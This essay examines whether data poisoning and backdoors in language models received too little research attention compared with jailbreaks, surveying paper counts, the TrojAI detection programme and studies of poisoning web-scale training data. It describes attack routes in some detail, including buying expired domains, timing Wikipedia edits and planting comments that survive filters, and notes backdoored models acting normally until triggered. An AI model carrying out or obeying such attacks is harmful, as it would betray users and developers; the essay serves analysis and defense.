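# Whether data poisoning and backdoors in large language models were neglected relative to jailbreaks

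## What are these attacks, and what would it mean to neglect one?

A large language model is a program that continues text. Developers build one by adjusting billions of numbers, called weights, until the program is good at predicting what comes next in an enormous collection of writing. They then train it further to answer questions, refuse some requests and operate other software. An attacker can try to make such a model misbehave in two broad ways. A training-time attack changes the model through its training data, training process or weights. A prompt-level attack works through the text that the finished model reads, without changing the model. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, much security research went into prompt-level attacks, and some researchers came to think that training-time attacks got less attention than they deserved. Whether they were right depends partly on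 how the attacks work and partly on what neglect means.

### From web page to assistant

Most companies disclose little about how they build their models. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide for researchers, distinguishes between proprietary models, open-weight models that anyone can download, and a rare group whose makers also publish the data and code. Olmo 3, from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), is one of these rare models, and *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents the model stage by stage.

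The raw material came mostly from Common Crawl, a nonprofit that regularly archives billions of web pages. Ettinger and colleagues took 104 of its snapshots, with a cutoff at the end of 2024, which gave them 252.6 billion documents. Simple rules removed spam and adult sites, pages that were too short or too long, text full of symbols or repetition, and anything not in English. That left 38.8 billion documents, and deleting duplicates reduced the number to 9.7 billion. The team then graded the remaining pages for quality, dropped poor ones and repeated some of the best up to seven times. These steps are meant to improve the text, and they would stop an attacker mainly where the attacker's pages resemble junk. Some developers add a security check, such as the pipeline in *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026), which also blocks web domains already known to be malicious. At this stage, more or less anyone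 who can publish a page, edit a wiki or post code in public can interfere.

The next step is pretraining, the first and largest training stage, in which the model learns to predict text. Olmo 3's pretraining mix held 5.93 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), about three quarters of them from Common Crawl. Building the base model took over 90% of the project's computing. The model then went through midtraining, a shorter stage that used 100 billion tokens of selected material. Other companies' models wrote a good part of that material, so in principle a flaw in one of those models could pass into Olmo.

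Post-training turns the pretrained model into an assistant. Developers show the model example answers (supervised fine-tuning), then pairs of better and worse answers (preference training), and then reward it for good results on tasks (reinforcement learning). This takes much less data than pretraining. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) gives 45 billion tokens for the Olmo 3 family, under 1% of the pretraining data. Fewer people contribute to this data, but they can include crowd workers, contractors and people who publish datasets. In the research agenda *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models*, Anwar, Saparov and colleagues (2024) point out that pretraining, instruction tuning and reinforcement learning from human feedback all draw on partly untrusted sources.

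After release, customers may fine-tune the model by training it a little more on their own data, and anyone may publish an altered copy of an open-weight model. These outside datasets, contractors, models and tools make up the model supply chain. In *Trained to betray*, Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026) describe how poisoned datasets and model checkpoints can lead to malicious code running on a victim's machine. In deployment, users type prompts, and the model reads web pages, emails and files that strangers wrote.

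### The basic terms

Data poisoning means placing harmful examples in training data so that the trained model behaves as the attacker wants. In a harmless case, a prankster could fill hundreds of web pages with the claim that badgers eat mostly marmalade, and a model trained on those pages could repeat it to everyone who asks about badgers.

A backdoor is something narrower, a hidden behaviour that appears only when a particular word, string or situation triggers it. Microsoft's *detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes it as a conditional instruction that the model has learned. Anwar and colleagues describe a harmless experiment that shows the mechanism. Some training documents stated that an AI named Pangolin answers in German, and the name then acted as a trigger, so the model wrote German when a prompt told it to play Pangolin.

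Poisoning data is only one way to create a backdoor. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley and colleagues, 2025) uses "data poisoning" only for attacks in which the attacker alters the data and the victim trains the model. It uses "model poisoning" for attacks in which the attacker controls the training and hands over a compromised model. Researchers have not always distinguished the two. Fendley and colleagues also found that researchers use "stealthiness" both for poison that is hard to detect and for poison that makes up a small share of the data, so two papers on stealthy poisoning may have measured different things.

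A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to give help that its developer trained it to refuse. For example, if a bookshop's model refuses to reveal the endings of detective novels, a customer might get the murderer's name by asking it to play a forgetful bookseller talking in his sleep. A prompt injection puts instructions in material that the model reads while doing something else. A lasagne recipe might contain a line, in white letters on a white page, telling any AI to finish with a fact about penguins. A user who asks for a summary of the recipe then gets the penguin fact as well. Anwar and colleagues describe a jailbreak as the user working against the model's creator, whereas in an injection of this kind a third party controls the source, and the user is often the one who suffers.

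Three measurements recur in the experiments. The attack success rate is the share of test cases in which the attacker's chosen behaviour appears, and it is hard to interpret without knowing which cases the researchers counted and how they judged success. Persistence is whether a backdoor still works after later training on clean data. The poisoning rate is the share of the training data that is poisoned, which is easy to confuse with the absolute amount. At a rate of 0.1%, a fine-tuning set of 10,000 examples contains ten poisoned examples, while a corpus the size of Olmo 3's contains almost six billion poisoned tokens.

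### How the attacks differ in practice

A threat model consists of the attacker's goals, knowledge and access. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes four kinds of access. Control of training data allows data poisoning, and control of the model allows tampering with its weights. Query access, which any user has, is enough for a jailbreak. Control of a resource that the model will read allows what the taxonomy calls indirect prompt injection.

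| Attack | Access needed | Cost to the attacker | Delay before effect | What the victim can see | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned web text | Pages that a crawler will collect | Low per page, with no guarantee that filters keep it | Months to years | Very little | Retrain on clean data, once someone has found the poison |
| Poisoned fine-tuning data | A place among the suppliers of data | Low to moderate | Until the next training run | More, since the dataset is small enough to inspect | Remove the examples and fine-tune again |
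| Tampered model | Control of the weights, and someone who installs them | Under $100 in one demonstration | Until installation | Little without the trigger | Swap in a clean model |
| Jailbreak | An ordinary user's access | Often only time | None | On a hosted service, the prompt in the logs | Block or train against that prompt; variants remain |
| Prompt injection | A page, email or file that the model will read | Low | Until the model reads it | The text itself, if anyone looks | Remove the text and restrict what the model may do |

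The demonstration in the cost column is by Katie Paxton-Fear, a security lecturer at Manchester Metropolitan University. She poisoned an open-weight model in about an hour, according to *AI 投毒成本低到嚇人* (2026), a report on the Taiwanese news site TechNews. The low cost covers only the tampering, not the work of persuading a worthwhile victim to install the poisoned model.

The attacks differ more in delay than in cost. Olmo 3 came out in November 2025 (Ai2, 2025), nearly eleven months after the cutoff for its web data. Its copy of Wikipedia was from March 2023, so anything planted there would have taken more than two and a half years to reach a user. *JoyAI-LLM Flash* appeared in April 2026 with web data running up to October 2025, a gap of about six months. An attacker who relies on the open web therefore has to wait, and cannot choose which model will train on the planted text. But developers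 keep reusing old snapshots, so a planted page in one of them can end up in the training data of new models for years.

Banerjee, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, notes that poisoned examples can compromise a model while "leaving no obvious fingerprints". Microsoft says backdoored models behave normally under almost all conditions, so ordinary testing is likely to miss them. Jailbreaks of a hosted chatbot are easier to observe in one respect, because they pass through the company's own servers.

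The repair column can mislead. A developer can block one jailbreak quickly, but Vassilev and colleagues report that current models remain highly vulnerable to jailbreaks as a class. The fix for poisoned pretraining data is to train again without the poison, which is expensive and helps only if the developer knows which data to leave out. Training the main 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model took about 56 days on 1,024 graphics processors, which Ettinger and colleagues estimate cost $2.75 million, and Olmo 3 is small compared with the leading commercial models.

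### Where the categories run together

Training-time and prompt-level attacks overlap more than the table shows. A backdoor needs a trigger, which normally arrives in a prompt. Vassilev and colleagues describe backdoors in which a planted word or phrase works as a universal jailbreak, so that anyone who types it gets answers the model would otherwise refuse. *Persistent Jailbreak Backdoor Attack* (2026) names both categories in its title.

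Prompt injection can similarly be combined with a backdoor. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Zhang, 2026) planted poison in pretraining data so that the finished agent, a model that runs commands on a computer, would execute the attacker's command when a trigger appeared. If such an agent also reads web pages, a stranger could put the trigger on a page without the user ever seeing it. *A Comprehensive Survey in LLM(-Agent) Full Stack Safety* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) also cites work that uses prompt injection to put backdoors into instruction-tuned models. A customer who fine-tunes a model until it stops refusing has carried out a training-time attack for the same purpose as a jailbreak. Anyone who sorts papers into two groups has to decide where these cases belong, and that decision can change the result.

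### Four things "neglected" might mean

The simplest complaint is that there were too few papers on data poisoning. Anwar and colleagues called data poisoning of language models "critically underresearched" in 2024, and *Understanding the Supply Chain and Risks of Large Language Model Applications* (2025) observed that most security studies of language models tested them with jailbreaks or other adversarial prompts. But Anwar and colleagues also thought research on jailbreaks and prompt injection was still in its infancy, despite considerable interest, so a shortage of papers on poisoning does not by itself show that poisoning was neglected relative to jailbreaks.

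Another complaint is that, even if there are plenty of papers, most study attackers unlike any a developer should fear. Fendley and colleagues note that many data-poisoning papers assume the attacker knows the victim's training procedure. Even a hundred experiments in which a rare word flips a sentiment classifier's verdict would be weak evidence about whether an outsider can corrupt a chatbot through the open web. Jailbreak research has methodological problems too. *Chasing Shadows* (2025) examined all 72 papers centred on language models that appeared at leading security and software-engineering conferences in 2023 and 2024, and found at least one of nine methodological pitfalls in every one, which is a reason to distrust raw paper counts for both topics.

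Developers might also have done too little to defend themselves, regardless of what academics published. Vassilev and colleagues recommend that dataset publishers post cryptographic hashes, a kind of fingerprint, so that developers can tell whether a page has changed since the publisher listed it. Anwar and colleagues suggest that developers plant harmless dummy poison in their own pretraining data and check whether it affects the model. Outsiders can rarely tell whether a company does either. If a company keeps its training data secret, its silence about these defenses is weak evidence that it doesn't use them, and even weaker evidence that it does.

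The same budget would produce far fewer papers on pretraining poisoning than on jailbreaks. A student can test jailbreaks with an ordinary account, but testing pretraining poisoning directly requires pretraining a model. Anwar and colleagues name this expense as a key obstacle and put the computing cost for the smallest Llama 2 model at roughly $300,000. A shortage of papers may therefore reflect the cost of each experiment, in which case the remedy is funding or shared computing, and criticizing researchers for their choice of topic would achieve little.

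### Too little by what standard?

Judging whether these complaints show neglect requires a standard for dividing attention, and there is no special reason to divide it equally. One possible standard is that attention should be proportional to expected harm, which is the probability of an attack multiplied by the damage it would do. Vassilev and colleagues define risk in much this way, by the extent of the threat and the severity of the outcome, though they decline to say how much risk is acceptable. Suppose, for illustration, that jailbreaks carried ten times the expected harm of training-time attacks and drew twenty times as many papers. Training-time attacks would then be neglected by this standard, because they drew half as many papers relative to jailbreaks as their expected harm warranted.

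The other possible standard is the value of one more study, which can give a different answer from the same numbers. It compares how much the next jailbreak paper and the next poisoning paper would each reduce future harm, per dollar or per month of work. The existing ratio matters only indirectly. In a thinly studied field, a single good experiment can settle whether a danger is real, which favours the less-studied topic even when its expected harm is modest. But the next poisoning experiment might cost as much as a hundred jailbreak experiments, or produce a finding that no one can act on. This standard seems the better guide to where a researcher should go next, but it is harder to apply from outside because it depends on guesses about future results.

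Both standards require an estimate of harm, and there is better evidence for jailbreaks than for backdoors. Jailbreaks work immediately and people post them online, so a lack of reports would suggest that they are rare. A well-made backdoor goes unreported until someone uses it and someone else traces the cause, so a lack of reports could mean either that models are safe or that nobody has detected the backdoors in them.

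A fair judgement of what researchers did in 2023 or 2024 has to rest on what they could have known at the time. The September 2024 agenda by Anwar and colleagues is a convenient record of that. Experiments had by then shown that poisoning worked during instruction tuning and during reinforcement learning from human feedback. Evidence on whether larger models were more vulnerable was thin and somewhat contradictory. Nobody had demonstrated a practical attack on a language model's pretraining data, though Anwar and colleagues judged that one was probably possible. Researchers in 2024 could therefore see that the question was open, and roughly what resources they would need to answer it. The finding that about 250 documents could backdoor models of quite different sizes came only in October 2025, so it cannot by itself show that anyone chose badly two years before.

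## How was attention divided before and after ChatGPT?

People worried about data poisoning long before jailbreaking. *Machine Learning Security against Data Poisoning* (2022) cites a description of it from 2008, fourteen years before ChatGPT. By 2020, a group of organisations had named it as the attack they feared most, and the US government was starting to pay researchers to look for backdoors. It is harder to establish whether training-time attacks received a smaller share of attention after ChatGPT, because hardly anyone has counted papers to compare them with jailbreaks.

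### Before ChatGPT

The modern backdoor dates from BadNets, a 2017 paper on image classifiers. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall et al., 2026) describes how the BadNets attackers supplied a model that did well on ordinary test images but misread a stop sign with a simple visual mark on it. The backdoor could survive even when a victim trained the model further for a new task. Other researchers soon showed how to add a backdoor without the original training data, and how to poison a dataset with images that looked normal. Neural Cleanse, an early defense, searched for a pattern for each image class that would make the model assign other images to that class. If one class needed an unusually small pattern, the model probably had a backdoor.

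Researchers began applying the same ideas to text in 2020. In *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models* (2020), Kurita, Michel and Neubig tampered with a language model so that a rare word would still change its classifications after the victim had fine-tuned it as a classifier. In *Concealed Data Poisoning Attacks on NLP Models* (2021), Wallace and colleagues made a chosen phrase control a sentiment classifier, using poisoned examples that never contained the phrase. In *You Autocomplete Me* (2021), Schuster and colleagues poisoned code-completion tools so that they suggested insecure settings. These models were small by later standards and mostly did one narrow job, but the papers already covered two attack routes that matter for chatbots, downloaded models and public code repositories.

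Companies knew about this work, if vaguely. Kumar, Nyström and colleagues (2020), all at Microsoft, interviewed 28 organisations for *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives*. They showed each one a list of eleven attacks and asked which would affect it most. Poisoning got 10 votes, well ahead of model stealing with 6. Backdoored models got 4. Adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to fool a finished model and were the nearest thing at the time to a prompt attack, got only 2. So about half the votes went to training-time attacks. (The published votes add up to 29, one more than the number of organisations, so there is a small slip somewhere.)

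Those answers are weak evidence of respondents' technical judgement. Attacks on the machine-learning supply chain got no votes and backdoored models got four, although the list illustrated both with the same paper. Respondents seem to have been reacting partly to the labels. Kumar and colleagues suspected that poisoning was popular partly because of Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that began posting offensive messages within a day of its launch in 2016, after Twitter users had manipulated it. One financial company said it worried that its own recommendations could be manipulated in the same way.

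Few of the organisations acted on this fear. Only six of the 28 were ready to assign staff to the problem, and 22 of the 25 that answered a question about their defenses did not secure their machine-learning systems at all. One security analyst said phishing and ordinary malware were the real threats and that attacks on machine learning looked "futuristic". The sample excluded startups, leaned heavily towards security-sensitive fields and came mostly from the United States and Europe.

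*Machine Learning Security in Industry* (2022) nevertheless repeated that the 28 organisations feared poisoning most, and *Machine Learning Security against Data Poisoning* called it the most feared threat at the time. The first paper also included its own survey of practitioners, some of whom reported encountering poisoning in practice and some altered inputs. Practitioners who dismissed an attack as irrelevant often did so because the way they deployed their system made it infeasible, and this explanation is more useful than knowing which attack they fear most.

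Academic researchers had meanwhile done an enormous amount of work on attacking models through their inputs. The security researcher Nicholas Carlini, quoted in Willison (2024), said that more than 9,000 papers on adversarial images had been written in ten years, with very little progress. When chatbots arrived, researchers adapted some of these methods. Anwar and colleagues describe how the standard attack on image classifiers, which uses the model's own gradients to find a damaging input, was modified to search for jailbreaks. So there was probably no single ranking of threats for ChatGPT to overturn, since companies said they feared poisoning while a large academic community was already used to attacking finished models through their inputs.

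### TrojAI

The best-documented public effort on backdoors from those years is TrojAI, a programme of IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community. The U.S. Army Research Office's *Broad Agency Announcement for TrojAI* (2019) invited proposals that May for a two-year project. Its example was a self-driving car that reads a stop sign as a speed limit because someone has put a yellow sticky note on it. Researchers were to write software that would return the probability that a finished model contained a trojan, or backdoor.

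The TrojAI call explicitly ruled out inspecting the training data, on the grounds that modern datasets could contain a billion items and were impractical to clean, and that the user of a model had often not trained it. Those reasons are sensible from a buyer's position. But the exclusion meant that TrojAI would mainly study how to detect existing backdoors, and would reveal little about how easily an outsider could insert one through the web.

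The scoring rule gave the largest penalties to confident wrong answers. If a detector gave a probability *p* that a model had a trojan, its penalty was −log *p* when the model had one and −log(1 − *p*) when it didn't. A 90% prediction therefore added about 0.1 if it was right and 2.3 if it was wrong. In the first stage, a detector had 24 hours to examine 100 hidden models, or about 14 minutes each.

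Work in IARPA's programme began with image classifiers in 2020 and moved on to sentiment classification and other language tasks in 2021. In 2022, IARPA extended the programme so that teams could also try to remove trojans. The first round on a large language model came only in April 2024, seventeen months after ChatGPT. Reese and colleagues explain that this work could not start until Meta released its LLaMA models in 2023, because teams needed access to the weights to inspect them. They list models with more than seven billion parameters, reasoning models and agents among the areas the programme's evaluations still did not cover.

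This work produced two methods of detection. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in a model's weights. It is fast, but it became less reliable as models grew. Trigger inversion works backwards from bad behaviour to the trigger that could have caused it. It did better on larger models but needed much more computing. Detectors of both kinds tended to learn the peculiarities of a particular test round. They also raised false alarms over what the teams called natural trojans, which are shortcuts a clean model has learned by accident, such as expecting grass wherever there is a cow. An attacker could exploit some of these much as they would a planted trojan. The teams could reduce the danger from a real trojan but could not guarantee that they had removed it.

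The language-model round made the best detectors look more reliable than they were. The top four teams scored a perfect 1.0 on a measure of how reliably a detector ranks backdoored models above clean ones, where guessing would score 0.5. But the test included only backdoored models that produced the attacker's text on more than 95% of inputs containing the trigger. When the evaluators ran the same four detectors on 12 models whose backdoors fell short of that threshold, performance varied widely and in the worst case dropped to roughly the level of guessing. This is a small sample, and in an earlier question-answering round, weaker backdoors were almost as easy to detect. Weaker backdoors still matter, though, because an attacker who can try a trigger many times doesn't need it to work 95% of the time.

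By the end of the TrojAI programme, its manager, Kristopher Reese, and his colleagues were describing large language models as a "security crisis" in which older detection methods no longer worked. In an interview for SIGNAL Media's *Intelligence Community AI Cybersecurity Program Achieves 'Massive Scientific Impact'*, Reese said the programme had produced more than 150 publications. Its final phase involved four research teams and four evaluation teams. TrojAI shows that backdoor research was funded from 2020 to 2024, but it is weaker evidence of funding for work on backdoors in chatbots, because most of its rounds dealt with other kinds of model.

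### Counting papers after ChatGPT

*Safety at Scale* (2025), a survey of 574 technical papers on the safety of large models, gives the most usable count for the period after 2022. Across the whole survey, jailbreaks, adversarial attacks and backdoors were the three most studied kinds of attack. But the survey also covers image classifiers and image generators, so its totals make backdoors look more popular than they were among people who study language models. Many people have put backdoors in image classifiers, which have no refusals for a jailbreak to get around.

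The survey's tables for language models alone contain the following numbers of papers.

| Topic | Attacks | Defenses | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 (part) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | 30 | 24 | 1 | 12 | 32 | 9 | 54 |
| Prompt injection | 12 | 5 | 1 | 5 | 9 | 2 | 17 |
| Backdoors and poisoning | 21 | 16 | 2 | 11 | 23 | 1 | 37 |

Jailbreak papers in the survey outnumber backdoor and poisoning papers by about three to two, and papers on all prompt-level attacks together outnumber them by nearly two to one. This gap is smaller than talk of neglect might suggest. It also seems to have opened later than one might expect from the release of ChatGPT, since the 2023 counts for jailbreaks and backdoors were almost equal. Some of that year's backdoor papers were presumably under way before ChatGPT came out. The yearly counts are small, though, and a few different choices by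 the survey team would change the pattern.

The totals also depend on how the survey classified borderline papers. Nine of its jailbreak papers are about fine-tuning that removes a model's refusals, or about defenses against it. One of its prompt-injection papers, PoisonedAlign, poisons the data for a model's alignment training. All ten concern training-time attacks. Five of the backdoor papers, however, leave the model's weights unchanged and hide the trigger in sample questions, in a chatbot's configuration prompt or in documents that the model retrieves. Reclassifying all fifteen gives 66 papers on prompt-level attacks and 42 on training-time attacks, a ratio of about 1.6 to one. Prompt-level attacks lead under either classification, but the size of the lead varies considerably.

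A more serious problem is how the survey team chose its papers. They searched by keyword for each type of model and each type of threat, then filtered the results by hand. This method covers every topic, but it may underrepresent topics with hundreds of near-identical papers. The true ratio could easily be more lopsided than 1.6 to one.

Of the 37 backdoor papers, 20 ran tests on SST-2, a standard dataset of sentences from film reviews that a model has to label as positive or negative. Jailbreak researchers were meanwhile attacking GPT-4 and Claude. SST-2 is convenient and can show that a trigger works, but it can't show much about whether a poisoned assistant would write insecure code or leak a customer's files. The survey also doesn't describe any of its 21 backdoor attacks as poisoning a language model's pretraining data. This fits the complaint that there were enough backdoor papers but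 too few about attackers a developer should fear, which seems to me a stronger complaint than any the totals support.

*Talk is (Not) Cheap* (Iyer, Jamshidi and colleagues, 2026) covers a much larger collection of papers, but it can't supply the missing ratio. It used a language model to extract attacks from 932 papers that appeared between early 2023 and mid-2026, and found jailbreaks in 712 of them and prompt injection in 192. There are about thirteen times as many jailbreak papers in this collection as in the *Safety at Scale* tables, which gives some idea of how much a survey leaves out.

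The audit deliberately excluded training-time attacks because Iyer and colleagues reasoned that other surveys covered them and that they involve a fundamentally different threat model. Their software still recorded 414 types of training-time attack, but this count can't be fairly compared with the 2,521 distinct attacks in the main dataset because the software was instructed to reject training-time techniques. Promptfoo, a company that makes tools for testing language models, built the database the papers came from and has not made its criteria for including papers public.

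The audit does show a change within prompt-level research. In late 2023, 92% of the distinct attacks aimed to get past a model's safety training. By the first half of 2026, that share had fallen to 74%, while the share that hijacked a model's tools or the system around it had grown from 5% to 16%. Some of the attention that jailbreaks lost therefore went to other attacks on finished models.

Another count, from 2026, covers every paper accepted since 2019 at three leading machine-learning conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS. A language model sorted 55,794 papers by title and abstract and put 2,328 under AI safety. Of these, 298 were about adversarial robustness and 286 about red-teaming, which means attacking a system to find its weaknesses. These figures don't show whether poisoning and backdoors received less attention than jailbreaks, because none of the 17 categories is for poisoning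 or backdoors. A backdoor paper might be under robustness, under safeguards or outside safety altogether, and the robustness papers might concern jailbreaks or altered photographs. The count also leaves out the specialist security conferences.

It does, however, show how much the field grew. The three conferences accepted 48 safety papers in 2022 and 744 in 2025. The number of poisoning papers could therefore have multiplied several times over while their share fell, in which case the topic would look neglected by share but not by number of papers.

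### Who complained, and about what

Anwar and colleagues made the clearest complaint about the lack of poisoning research, writing in 2024 that work on language models' vulnerability to poisoning had been "limited thus far". They did not count papers, but they cited four that had poisoned instruction tuning or reinforcement learning from human feedback. For jailbreaks, they listed whole families of techniques, including role-play, ciphers, rare languages, pictures made of typed characters, and prompts padded with a very large number of examples.

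Their agenda still included research on jailbreaks. Its chapter on prompt-level attacks ends with eleven open questions, and its chapter on poisoning ends with six. One of the eleven is how to measure a jailbreak's success in a standard way, since researchers tended to create a new test for each paper.

Javier Rando, one of the agenda's contributors, later made a similar but distinct complaint. In *Do Not Write That Jailbreak Paper*, Rando (2025) argued that jailbreaking had become "a new sort of ImageNet competition". Research teams competed for years to raise their accuracy on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, often by small amounts. Rando thought too many jailbreak papers did the same, taking a known weakness and reporting a success rate a few points higher.

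Rando proposed that researchers starting a project ask whether it will find a new vulnerability that explains how security fails or just exploit an old one somewhat better. A paper that defeats a defense its makers call robust would pass this test, as would one that examines a new kind of system, such as an agent, but another fictional scenario for a role-play jailbreak would not. Rando also pointed out that researchers still tested defenses with GCG, an automated jailbreak method from 2023, and had mostly ignored its slightly improved successors.

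The audit by Iyer and colleagues offers some support. They found GCG in 376 papers under 29 names, and estimated that only about a fifth of newly reported attacks added anything to their classification. The second figure is a rough indication because it depends on a language model's judgement of what counts as new.

Rando recorded three replies from colleagues. The first was that researchers are bad at judging the importance of their own work, so reviewers should do more of it. Rando agreed, but thought an essay could still prompt people to reflect. The second was that even incremental papers bring people into the field and build up knowledge that may lead to a breakthrough. Rando largely agreed, but answered that the same people might achieve more on a less crowded problem. The third was that all this work might be making models safer. Rando granted that commercial systems had become harder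 to break, but attributed most of the improvement to extra components around closed models, and noted that they had each been broken in some way.

This exchange doesn't show that poisoning in particular deserved the effort, since a researcher who took Rando's advice could just as well turn to attacks on agents. But if the next jailbreak paper is likely to be a minor variation, the field loses little when its author works on poisoning instead, even if jailbreaks cause more harm overall. The exchange doesn't settle how many jailbreak papers are that dispensable, and the reply about building a community is a fair reason to think there are fewer than it seems.

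### Prizes, official lists and expert opinion

Money and recognition may also have drawn people to jailbreaks. In August 2024 Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a new jailbreak that worked across many kinds of forbidden request. Such an offer is simple to run, because the company already has the product and can check a claim by trying the prompt. A prize for finding backdoors takes more preparation. The organisers usually have to plant the backdoors themselves, because nobody can be sure that a commercial model contains one.

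Several organisers ran competitions for finding backdoors. TrojAI published a leaderboard, and ExecutiveGov's *NIST IARPA Host Challenge to Detect Trojan Attacks Against AI Systems* (2023) reported that anyone able to build a detector could enter. Reese and colleagues later admitted that they had hoped for more involvement from outside researchers. The Center for AI Safety ran a contest in 2023, and *Competition Report* (2024) documents another, in which entrants searched for secret triggers in language models that otherwise refused harmful requests. However, backdoor hunters had no live product on which a lucky amateur could succeed in an afternoon.

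Prompt competitions also produced more data that other researchers could easily use. The tables in *Safety at Scale* include attacks and defenses tested on data from the HackAPrompt contest and the online game Tensor Trust, in both of which people tried to trick models. Every failed attempt is a usable example. TrojAI also released data, consisting of clean and backdoored models, but using it takes considerably more skill and computing than reading a list of prompts.

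Poisoning was more prominent in official lists of risks than in the paper counts. OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes widely used rankings of software risks, put prompt injection first in its 2023 list for applications built on language models, training data poisoning third, and supply chain vulnerabilities fifth. In the 2025 edition, prompt injection was still first, the supply chain had risen to third, and data and model poisoning was fourth. OWASP treats jailbreaking as a form of prompt injection, so the top entry covers both.

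NIST's 2025 taxonomy, which is meant to provide a shared vocabulary, covers poisoning and tampered models alongside prompt-level attacks without ranking them. Neither publication measures how much harm each attack has done, and adding an attack to a list takes little effort.

Expert surveys mostly cover broader questions than whether poisoning or jailbreaks deserved more work. *Expert Survey* collected ratings from 53 specialists on the importance and tractability of 105 research areas in AI safety and security. The areas its summary singles out include tests for dangerous capabilities, the study of how abilities emerge as models grow, and better oversight of agents, but not jailbreaks or poisoning.

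Irregular's *Introducing AI Security Priorities* ranks projects by importance and by cost-effectiveness. The most cost-effective projects are shared resources, assessment protocols and ways of responding to incidents. The most important tend to need difficult technical research or cooperation between governments and companies. These divisions, too, are not based on the type of attack. A shared procedure for investigating incidents would help with a poisoned model as much as with a jailbroken one, so a funder who followed this ranking could improve defenses against both without first deciding which had been neglected.

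## Can an outsider get poisoned text into a pretraining corpus?

Outsiders write most of what goes into a pretraining corpus, so getting some text in is easy. But an attacker needs to get particular text in, and enough of it to affect the finished model after the developer has filtered the corpus. Researchers were slow to study whether an attacker could do this. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) pointed to hundreds of papers in which researchers assumed an attacker could alter the training data and studied the damage that would follow. Carlini and colleagues tested that assumption. Their observation about the earlier papers supports the complaint about unrealistic attackers.

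### Expired domains and timed edits

The first route depends on how some datasets are distributed. A dataset of captioned images can contain billions of images, which are expensive to store and often belong to someone else. Its maintainers may therefore publish only a list of web addresses and captions, and each user downloads the images from the original sites. Some site owners later let their domain names expire. Anyone can then buy one of these domains and put a different image at the old address, and people who download the dataset after that get the new image with the old caption.

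Carlini and colleagues estimated what an attacker would pay to control images in ten datasets by buying the expired domains that had hosted them. Controlling at least 0.01% of a dataset's images would typically cost $60 a year or less. Older datasets were easier to poison, but new ones were vulnerable too. On the day COYO-700M came out, domains hosting 0.1% of its images had expired and would have cost less than $1,000 in total. To see whether anybody still downloaded the images, the team bought six expired domains per dataset and answered every request with an error message. They counted over 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. In a private copy of one dataset of roughly 400 million images, they replaced 1,000 images for each of ten target labels and trained a model on it. For 60% of the targets, the model gave a chosen picture the attacker's label.

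The $60 price doesn't apply to the text that language models mostly learn from. Common Crawl stores a page's contents when it visits, so someone who buys the domain a year later can't change the stored copy and has to wait for the next visit.

The second route does involve text. Wikipedia's editors usually undo vandalism within minutes, but model developers train on periodic snapshots of the encyclopedia, which keep whatever is on a page at that moment. Because the English snapshots followed a regular schedule, an attacker could time edits to be captured before they were undone. From 18 months of edit records, Carlini and colleagues estimated that this could work for 6.5% of articles. They made no edits themselves, and they expected editing limits and bans to stop anyone from reaching that figure in practice. Of 35 other language editions, 22 looked easier to poison than the English one,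 with estimates as high as 25.3% of articles.

In response, the keepers of six datasets added hashes, and Carlini's team added an option to check them to the most popular download tool. The check also rejects many harmless images. Of 2.9 million images from one older dataset that were still online, only 1.1 million matched their original hash, mostly because websites resize and recompress pictures for innocent reasons. The keepers of LAION-400M therefore made the check optional. Three large datasets released after the first version of the paper still had no hashes. For Wikipedia, the team suggested taking articles in random order, or holding a snapshot back for a day so that moderators could clean it. Wikimedia's researchers acknowledged the problem, but Carlini and colleagues don't record any change to the snapshots.

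The conference reviewers who accepted the paper complained that the attack worked only where standard integrity checks were missing. Carlini and colleagues replied that every large dataset of the previous decade lacked those checks. Both points are fair, since the weakness was elementary and almost nobody had fixed it. The team also looked for signs that someone had already used the expired-domain attack, and the one suspicious domain they found belonged to a speculator who was showing advertisements.

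### Following a comment through the filters

Three years after that paper, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, tracked planted text through a developer's filters. They also chose the comment sections of ordinary websites as their route, because they wanted more reach than Wikipedia, which supplies only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, the text collection used to train Olmo 3.

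The team took pages that Common Crawl had collected in December 2025, replaced existing comments with their own, and ran the pages through the public tools that Olmo 3's developers use. They posted nothing on real sites. The planted comments were short question-and-answer pairs that averaged 37.5 words.

They found comments on 3.4% of the pages. When software stripped the pages down to plain text, 71.9% of the planted comments survived. The filters were much harsher. Of the pages that remained, 28.8% passed the rules on length, repetition and so on, 40.4% of those passed the checks for English, and 47.1% of those passed the quality filter, which leaves 5.5%. Multiplying the three main steps gives the chance that an attempt on a randomly chosen page ends up in the corpus:

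0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or about 0.13%

The filters evaluate whole pages, so a comment's content matters little. Pages with their original comments got through 7.2% of the time, which Graf and colleagues did not consider significantly different from the rate for pages with planted comments. They also had a language model rewrite planted comments over several rounds, with feedback on which had survived, but this didn't noticeably help.

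### How many pages would an attacker need?

An attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages (250 ÷ 0.0013) to place the 250 documents that sufficed in the October 2025 backdoor experiment. Graf and colleagues allow for some error and put the number between 100,000 and a million, which they consider feasible for automated commenting.

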